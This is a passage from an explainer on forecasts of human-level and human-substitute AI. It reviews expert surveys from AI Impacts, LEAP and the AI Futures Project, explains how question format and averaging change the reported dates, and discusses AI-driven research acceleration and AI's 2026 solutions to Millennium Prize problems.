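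The success of AI so far slightly favors the evolvability premise, which holds that intelligence was not hard to evolve. If workable programs for intelligence are rare, a search might well fail even with good examples to learn from. Someone might therefore give today's level of success a probability of 80% if the premise is true and 60% if it is false. That person should then raise their confidence in the premise from, say, 50% to about 57%. A program that developed general intelligence in a simulated world, without any human examples, would be far stronger evidence, but experiments in artificial evolution have produced nothing close to that.

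The point matters much less to whether engineers can build human-substitute AI. They already have human-written text to train AI on, and an employer who needs the accounts done won't care whether the software could have existed without human accountants to learn from. AI's progress also makes the transfer premise more credible, but mostly by making it more likely that engineers will succeed however intelligence evolved. The case for human-substitute AI therefore depends less on evolution as AI improves.

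Erden argues that no model can learn from data that its training set lacks. If so, AI that learns from text could not extend human knowledge. The Riemann proof is a counterexample to the strongest version of Erden's claim, since nobody had written that proof before. It is less clear whether AI can be as original where no computer can check its ideas.

Erden's other main objection is that AI does not learn on the job the way a new employee gradually learns how a company works. A neural network trained on a new task tends to lose what it learned before, and what a model picks up during a conversation does not permanently change it. AI systems can partly make up for this by keeping notes, as the models in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests did over runs of up to 120 hours. Recent models also kept improving for longer. With Claude Fable 5.1, 43% of runs improved on their solution after the first 30 hours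 of computing, compared with 21% with GPT-5. But a few days is still much shorter than a career, and notes may not be enough for skills that are hard to put into words.

### What would settle the matter

A near-perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would not prove that human-substitute AI had arrived, because the index leaves out physical labour, dealing directly with clients, and work whose results take a long time to judge. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that the index's projects are well defined and largely self-contained, so even high scores would not imply that AI could take over a whole profession.

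A more decisive test would resemble the employment test Nilsson proposed, but with real jobs instead of exams. Researchers would choose jobs at random from the whole economy, including hospital, kitchen and construction jobs, and give each one to an AI system for a year. The system would get the training and instructions a new employee gets, and would have to deal with customers, changing priorities and unclear requests. Supervisors would then decide whether to keep it on at its full cost, including the time people spent checking and correcting its work. The target would be met if they kept it on in nearly all the jobs and it cost less than a human employee.

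Employers' hiring decisions may settle the question before any researcher runs such a test. If companies in most industries stopped replacing workers who left, and produced as much as before at lower cost, little doubt would remain. Continued hiring would be weaker evidence for the opposite answer, because companies take time to adopt AI.

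## When experts expect it

For more than fifty years, researchers have asked AI specialists when machines will match people. The most recent answers range from a substantial chance before 2028 to a 50% chance by the late 2050s. These dates come from different groups answering different questions, so they mean little unless the reader knows who was asked and what they were asked.

### How to read a forecast

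A forecast of this kind usually gives the probability that AI will arrive by each of several years. Suppose someone gives 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. Their median is 2045, the year they put at 50%, and the 70 years between their 10% and 90% points show how unsure they are. Someone with the same median who put 10% at 2043 and 90% at 2047 would be claiming to know far more about when AI will arrive.

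A group's median forecast is often the middle answer. If five experts say 2030, 2035, 2050, 2090 and 2150, the median is 2050, and it would still be 2050 if the last expert changed their answer to "never".

AI Impacts combines answers differently. It asks each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fits a smooth curve to each person's three points, and averages the curves. Fitting and averaging both require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Averaging can produce a median that no respondent believes in. Suppose one of two respondents is sure that AI will arrive in the 2030s and the other is sure that it will arrive in the 2080s. The average curve reaches 50% by the end of 2039 and stays there for forty years, so every year in that gap counts as a median.

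Experts disagree a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper on the LEAP panel's early results, attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of problems in mathematics. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or higher, and another quarter at about 30% or lower.

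### Surveys before 2023

The British AI researcher Donald Michie published one of the first polls in 1973. Most of the 67 British and American computer scientists he asked thought machines with adult human intelligence were at least 50 years away.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The poll's definition was less demanding than the one AI Impacts later used, because a machine only had to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

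AI Impacts ran its first survey in 2016 and its second in 2022, when 738 researchers took part. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061 in the first survey and by 2060 in the second.

### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT. According to its methods *FAQ*, it wrote to about 20,000 people, all the researchers it could contact who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about AI's dangers would not be more likely to reply. AI Impacts also paid respondents and sent many reminders. About 15% of those it contacted answered, or 2,778 researchers.

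To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of the questions, and 1,714 people answered the one about HLMI. Some named the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the probability that it would be feasible within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The published forecast combines both sets of answers.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, presents the results of the 2023 survey and appeared in a journal in October 2025. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, a much larger shift in one year than in the previous six. Respondents who were asked instead about full automation of labor gave a 50% chance by 2116, although the two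 targets are almost the same.

More people took part than in 2022, which made the average opinion easier to estimate. But Grace and colleagues warn that researchers had not necessarily come closer to agreeing. Individual forecasts for HLMI still varied widely.

The 2047 forecast is also conditional, because respondents were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A war or a worldwide ban on AI research could therefore delay HLMI without proving the forecast wrong. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance of a disruption that would delay HLMI past 2047, the overall chance of HLMI by 2047 falls from 50% to 45%.

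Respondents thought AI would probably be able to do most of the narrower tasks in the survey well over a decade before it could do everything. The survey asked about 39 of these tasks, including folding laundry, building a payment website from scratch and writing a song that listeners could not tell from a hit artist's own work. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to try. For 33 of the 39, the combined forecast gave at least a 50% chance that the task would be feasible within ten years.

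AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in a fourth round in December 2024. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI seems to have solved one less than two years after the survey. Todd points to OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems, followed in November.

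### The LEAP panel of spring 2026

LEAP's experts include AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute also puts its questions to superforecasters and members of the public. In the eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked when AGI would arrive, defined as affordable AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all desk work.

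Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then named the year in which they would expect this, if it happens. The experts' median probability was 80%. Their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, but their median year was 2047.

It would be easy to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but that leaves out the condition. The dates describe only those futures in which most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert sees a 20% chance that this won't happen. To get the overall chance by a given year, one has to multiply the conditional chance by 0.8:

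| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance is therefore only 40% by 2050. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them puts the overall median at about 2057. Ignoring the condition makes AGI seem about seven years closer than the experts' answers imply.

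The error is larger for later dates. For the overall chance to reach 75%, the conditional chance must reach nearly 94%. Based on the experts' answers, that would happen well after 2065, in about 2091 by the same straight-line method.

These figures are rough because the 80% and the 2050 are median answers to two separate questions, and any one expert may not have given both. A better calculation would work out each expert's overall forecast and then take the median. For superforecasters, the overall chance by 2047 is again 40%. If their answers were as spread out as the experts', their overall median would fall in the mid-2050s.

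The question also concerns what panellists will agree on, which may differ from what exists. AGI could be on sale for some time before half of a panel accepts that it meets the definition. An earlier LEAP result shows that such forecasts are easy to misread. *Introducing LEAP*, an announcement of the first results, said the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI would outcompete any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. A commenter who had checked the full report disputed that description of the forecast.

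Other answers from the same round help explain why the AGI date is so late. Panellists forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Even assuming AGI arrives this century, the experts left about twenty years between AI that can reliably do a day's programming and AI that can do nearly all desk work. They seem to think much of the difficulty lies outside programming, or in work that takes longer than a day.

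Panellists had become more confident about AI's importance over the previous nine months. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9, which includes the invention of agriculture, and 11% to level 10, which would be comparable to the rise of humans.

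The next round ran from 19 May to 10 June and covered dangers instead of AGI dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters in that round judged a major AI-driven disaster more likely than not by 2050. The institute planned to ask about AI's benefits after that. The panellists therefore gave their AGI dates before the mathematical results of autumn 2026.

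### Groups that expect it sooner

People who work on AI safety gave much earlier dates even before those results. In February 2026, the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields, surveyed its participants, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers publicly. For the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, the middle half of the answers ran from about 2032 to 2037. For a 25% chance, the middle half ran from about 2028 to 2032.

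People who chose to enter a 2025 forecasting contest expected human-level AI even sooner. Their median date for HLMI was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The AI Futures Project, which helped organise the contest, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely quickly. The contest defined HLMI as AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. Unlike the AI Impacts definition, this leaves out physical work.

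Two forecasters at the AI Futures Project were very uncertain about when superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would arrive. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. His colleague Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2165.

In November the group sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They mean AI that a company would choose, working alone, over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This forecast doesn't cover physical work.

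Their main evidence was a report by METR on progress at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Their most aggressive forecast from August had put the chance of an effect this large by November at less than 4%.

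They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each gain in AI ability on the speed of software research | July or December 2027 |
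| Run the group's own model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The close agreement is weaker evidence because several of the methods rely on recent evidence about one company. METR's estimate is also very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its old pace. If it were 1.3 times, AI's own contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues assumed that factor for May 2026 in one version of their calculation, which made their model's forecast later because it implied that AI's effect had been growing more slowly.

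Other forecasters moved in the same direction, though not always as far. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if there were no deliberate slowdown and still nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) describes experts who think superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027 because AI is speeding up research.

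In another survey of AI researchers reported that month, more than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Someone could hold this opinion about policy whether they expected human-substitute AI in two years or in thirty.

### Why some expect it much later

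In 2025, Ege Erdil argued for a much later date, expecting the full automation of work that people can do remotely in about 2045. He thought AI still lacked important abilities, such as carrying out long projects coherently, and that supplying them would take far more computing power. He also doubted that AI could speed up its own development very much by automating researchers' work, because research depends on having the computers and time to run experiments, as well as on ideas.

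He and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about the last point. If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, each advance makes the next one come sooner, and twenty years of ordinary progress might take two or three. But if experiments are the bottleneck, even a laboratory with a million AI researchers would spend most of its time waiting for results.

METR's estimate is some evidence against Erdil's view because it concerns how fast the AI improves, not just how fast the staff write code. A team that writes code three times as fast may produce only slightly better models if its experiments take as long as before. If the AI is improving 1.7 times as fast overall, that would suggest experiments have held progress back less than he expected. The acceleration might not continue, though, since the shortage of computing power could become more serious as AI takes over the rest of the work.

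In 2023, AI researchers were divided on how quickly AI would advance after reaching human level. AI Impacts described to them an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But most respondents evidently did not expect far more capable AI to follow human-level AI at once. The median respondent put a 10% chance on AI becoming vastly better than people at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and a 60% chance within thirty years.

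### What the forecasters base their dates on

Forecasters who explain their dates mostly cite recent AI progress. Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He based his case on four sources of improvement that he expected to last until 2028: training models on more data, training them further by trial and error, letting them think for longer before answering, and building software that helps them carry out tasks. The AI Futures Project extrapolates trends in research ability and automation.

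Experience in their own fields may also have influenced the researchers in the AI Impacts survey. In 2023, 60% said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, and 17% said it had been faster in the first. They also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they joined it. If progress continued at the same average rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, a little sooner than the 24 years in the combined forecast for HLMI.

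LEAP panellists explain their forecasts in writing, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* analyses 1.7 million words of these explanations to find what leads them to expect fast or slow progress. In spring 2026, the panel also considered which factors would make AGI possible by 2040 and which would prevent it.

Todd and the AI Futures Project do not cite the evolutionary argument as a reason for their forecasts. Many forecasters may accept the argument, but it does little to help them choose between 2030 and 2060. Cotra's 2020 forecast is the best-known one that does use it, though she gave the evolution anchor little weight.

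## Why the reported dates differ and how far to trust them

In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned AI researchers to answer one of two very similar questions, and the two groups' answers were 69 years apart. One group gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, by 2047. The other gave a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation, by 2116. Because the assignment was random, the gap must come mostly from the questions rather than from differences between the groups.

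### Tasks and occupations

The gap appeared in earlier surveys too. In 2016 the two dates were 2061 and 2136, and in 2022 they were 2060 and 2164. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they point to several differences between the questions that might contribute.

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this difference in wording can't explain much of the gap. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years but FAOL only a 10% chance within 50. For the missing assumption to account for that gap, respondents would have had to think a major disruption at least 80% likely.

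The order of the questions is a more likely explanation for the gap. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and estimate when that would happen. Respondents who got the HLMI question weren't asked any of this first, and may have pictured ordinary tasks instead of the hardest ones. If so, the later FAOL date could be the more carefully considered one, since machines can't do every job until they can do the hardest. AI Impacts could test this by leaving out the preliminary questions for half the respondents.

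Respondents may also think a job involves more than its tasks. For example, a head teacher has to take responsibility for a school, which is hard to list as a task. The definitions included an instruction to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, but people don't always follow such instructions.

Adamczewski argues that the two questions are two wordings of one question, and that AI Impacts should publish a single combined date because people will otherwise pick whichever date they prefer. He looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two results. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

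### A year or a probability

Half the respondents named years for given probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for given years. Someone with settled views would give consistent answers either way, but the second group's forecasts were much later. Their combined forecast for HLMI reached 50% after 34 years, compared with 17 for the first group. The published date of 2047 merges a forecast of about 2040 with one of about 2057.

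The wording and the format of the question both change the typical answer, as Adamczewski's figures show:

| Target | Median number of years until a 50% chance | Median probability within a fixed period |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (tasks) | 20 | 50% within 40 years |
| FAOL (occupations) | 70 | 10% within 50 years |

The effect also appears when the question is about a single job. About 85% of respondents chose 2043 or earlier when asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do a shop assistant's job. Others were asked how likely machines were to be able to do that job by 2043, and their median answer was only 50%.

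One possible reason is that people asked to name years start from a best guess and stay close to it, while people given periods of 10, 20 and 40 years spread their probability across all of them. Neither habit is obviously more accurate. A question's format can have a far larger effect outside AI timelines. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which the public's estimates of AI's danger to humanity differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked and whether they gave examples of other unlikely events.

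### From individual answers to one curve

AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers. This type of curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, while the probability on the fitted curve was 99.98%. But the combined forecast barely changed when Adamczewski refitted the answers with curves that pass through all three points.

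The choice between averaging the curves and taking their median matters more. Suppose nine experts give AI a 2% chance of arriving by 2040 and a tenth gives it 90%. The average is 10.8%, but the median is 2%. The survey's widely quoted 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 depends partly on averaging. Among respondents who named a year for a 10% chance, the median answer was 2028. Among those who gave probabilities, the median for 2033 was 10%. The average reached 10% earlier because a minority expected HLMI very soon.

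Averaging has the opposite effect at the far end of the curve. If more than a fifth of respondents think something will practically never happen, the average can't reach 80% however confident everyone else is. These are Adamczewski's results for three ways of combining the 2023 answers:

| Answers combined | Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only | Average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
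| FAOL only | Average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, with equal weight | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His date for a 50% chance of FAOL differs slightly from the published 2116. He prefers the last row but has very low confidence that the median is better than the average. He is much more confident that AI Impacts should show how much respondents disagree. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. Many of them answered different questions, so some of that spread comes from the wording rather than real disagreement.

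### Who answered and who did not

The 2023 survey's response rate of about 15% is not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%. That analysis implied a rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't.

To look for signs of this, AI Impacts found personal details for many of the people who had not replied and compared them with those who had. Women were about a tenth of the researchers contacted but replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate, so they made up roughly 7% of respondents. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, and they expected HLMI sooner than others. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the combined date slightly earlier.

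People worried about AI's dangers might have been more willing to take part, but only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Of those who began answering, 95% finished, so few people quit when they reached the questions about danger. AI Impacts found that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of such machines gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else. This comparison is a good test of the survey's results on danger, but a less direct test of its dates.

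These checks make a large bias unlikely but don't rule it out. Researchers who think the question is silly may have deleted the invitation, and checking their age, sex and nationality wouldn't show this.

### Which experts to ask

People who publish at AI conferences know how the technology works, but few have practice at forecasting. Most study one part of the field, and replacing human labour also depends on costs, robots and what other people's jobs involve. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

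Staff at AI companies use the newest systems all day and may see results before anyone else. They also tend to have joined because they believed in the technology, and many have a financial stake in its success. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff, but only 39% of American adults, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

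Either better information or bias could explain this difference. Anthropic's staff also do unusual work, much of it on computers and well suited to AI, so even if they are right about their own jobs, they may be wrong about everyone else's. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They found a similar divide, with researchers in universities more sceptical of AI causing explosive growth than those in the leading companies.

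Economists know more about how firms adopt new technology. They are probably biased toward expecting AI to spread as slowly as electricity did, which would mislead them if AI can install itself or speed up its own development. They may also answer a question about what machines could do as if it were about what employers will do. People who work on AI safety are biased toward early dates, because many chose that career after concluding that powerful AI might arrive soon.

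Superforecasters have proved accurate mostly on political and economic events that were months away. They do well partly by assuming that things usually change slowly, which may fail when a technology is improving fast. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20% that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, while superforecasters gave 8%. But superforecasters aren't always more cautious. On the LEAP panel in spring 2026, their median year for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'.

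No group is clearly the right one to ask, so agreement between groups with different biases is better evidence than any one group's confidence.

### How a probability becomes a prediction

A 50% chance by 2047 means that respondents think HLMI is as likely to arrive after 2047 as before it. Journalists often report this as "experts predict human-level AI by 2047". The same survey could also support the headlines "Human-level AI possible within four years" (from the 10% chance by 2027) and "Full automation a century away". A reader who saw only one of these three headlines would be badly misled.

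According to the headline on Croxton's article, experts say superintelligence "may arrive as soon as next year". The phrase "as soon as" gives the early end of a range, which is useful to someone preparing for a bad surprise but isn't the date those experts consider most likely.

Reported dates also become outdated. People still quote 2047, although AI Impacts has since published the results of its 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

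Even the people who run a survey can misreport its results. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave the LEAP panel three descriptions of AI in 2030, based on slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each description best matched reality. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen.

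The share of votes an expert expects an outcome to get can differ greatly from the probability they give it. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might give that candidate a 90% chance of winning. Reading the share as a probability can also make an outcome look much likelier than the expert thinks it is. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose that description if rapid progress happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%, or 21.5%, more than twice the probability the expert gave.

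An EA Forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, raised this problem in November 2025. It also objected that panellists had no option for very little progress, because even the "slow" description included AI that could do half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. A co-author of the LEAP report defended the question in the comments, saying that asking about a future vote gives the institute a result it can use to score and reward forecasters, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the "slow" level.

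By 2 December the institute had corrected both its report and *Introducing LEAP*, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid description. The new wording is accurate, but the probability that most readers wanted to know cannot be calculated from the answers. Some panellists may also have misread the question and given a probability instead.

In a much-quoted result from a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question did not ask when AGI would arrive, so the result doesn't show that most experts think it is far away, though some people cite it as evidence of that. The 76% could include researchers who expect a new idea to produce AGI by 2030, and the other 24% could include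 some who think current methods will need fifty more years of building larger computers.

Respondents may also have differed on what counted as a current approach. Since 2024, companies have improved models a lot by training them through trial and error and letting them reason for longer before they answer, which one respondent might call scaling and another a new method. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that experts agree AGI needs only bigger models.

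### How earlier predictions turned out

Several famous predictions of human-level AI were much too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later disputed the quotation. In 1988 Moravec projected human-level AI for about 2010.

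People remember these predictions partly because they failed so badly. Michie's 1973 poll, in which most respondents expected to wait at least 50 years, has held up much better. Another popular reason for ignoring experts rests on a spreadsheet mistake. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala concluded that experts' predictions about AI were indistinguishable from those of other people. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced this finding to the mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The correction removes evidence that experts know no more than anyone else, but doesn't show that they forecast well.

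Recent forecasts of specific milestones have more often been too late. Todd compared his own forecasts and those of several groups with what happened over 18 months:

| Milestone | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasters | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
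| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

He thinks superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen.

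Todd had already argued that AGI might come by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to score, so his comparison is not conclusive. He also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The AI Futures Project found that entrants in its 2025 contest were about right on test scores, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. For 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked researchers about in 2016, those surveyed in 2023 gave a later date than the 2016 group had.

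The early and the recent errors may both arise because people underestimate how quickly AI will master a well-defined task and how much work will remain once it has. Simon and Minsky were predicting machines that could do everything, while the forecasts in Todd's table mostly concern tests with definite answers. So it would be a mistake to move forecasters' dates for human-substitute AI earlier by the number of years they missed on mathematics.

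### One forecast that has come due

In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and it happened the next year. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result on 8 September. Some critics think OpenAI exploited a loophole in the problem by adding a specially designed outside force to the fluid, according to 陳 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半*. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November left no such doubt. It was also a hard and important case, since the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the hypothesis the "most classical and compelling" of the problems.

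The median expert's forecast could still be right, since an event with a 60% chance should happen more often than not, but the event came surprisingly early. A 60% chance over fifteen years is only about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year. Experts who expected AI to improve steadily would presumably have put the first year's chance even lower. Todd, who was more optimistic than most about AI, gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

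A single result can still help a reader choose between forecasters. Suppose a reader equally trusts two LEAP experts, one who said 81% and one who said 30%. If the chance is the same every year, those answers imply about a 10.5% and a 2.3% chance of success in the first year. Success in that year is therefore about 4.5 times as likely if the first expert is right, and it should raise the reader's confidence in that expert from 50% to about 82%.

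But that confidence applies to the expert's view of AI and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The expert may have no special knowledge of nursing or office management. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing mathematical problem, so even people who study AI have a poor sense of which abilities will come first. AI solved hundreds of other problems in autumn 2026, but one underlying advance probably produced most of those solutions, so they don't count as hundreds of independent tests.

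Researchers need many unrelated forecasts to find out whether experts' probabilities are reliable. Even if a perfectly reliable forecaster gave 60% to each of 20 unrelated events, the number that happened would be from 10 to 14 only about three times in four. LEAP was set up to collect many forecasts of this kind, but its forecasts for AGI will take decades to score.

### What a reported date can tell a reader

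A survey date is evidence of what one group believed at one time, accurate to within a decade or two at best. Changing only the format of the question moved the HLMI date by 17 years, so a ten-year gap between surveys that asked different questions is no reason to think the two groups disagree.

A change in the answers to the same question is more informative. Between 2022 and 2023 the HLMI date moved 13 years closer. The format of the question can't explain that, because even the respondents who gave the later answers in 2023 expected HLMI sooner than the whole group had in 2022. Still, the size of the change is hard to take literally, because the average date for the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys moved by only one year. Respondents had become much more optimistic about the distant future, while their near-term expectations had changed little.

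It also helps to ask for two points on the curve instead of one. Adamczewski suggests saying that researchers think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably (80%) will be by 2103. Unlike a single year in the middle, this range encourages someone choosing a career or writing a law to prepare for both an early and a late arrival. The respondents could not have known about the progress of 2026, so anyone using their figures now should allow for it.
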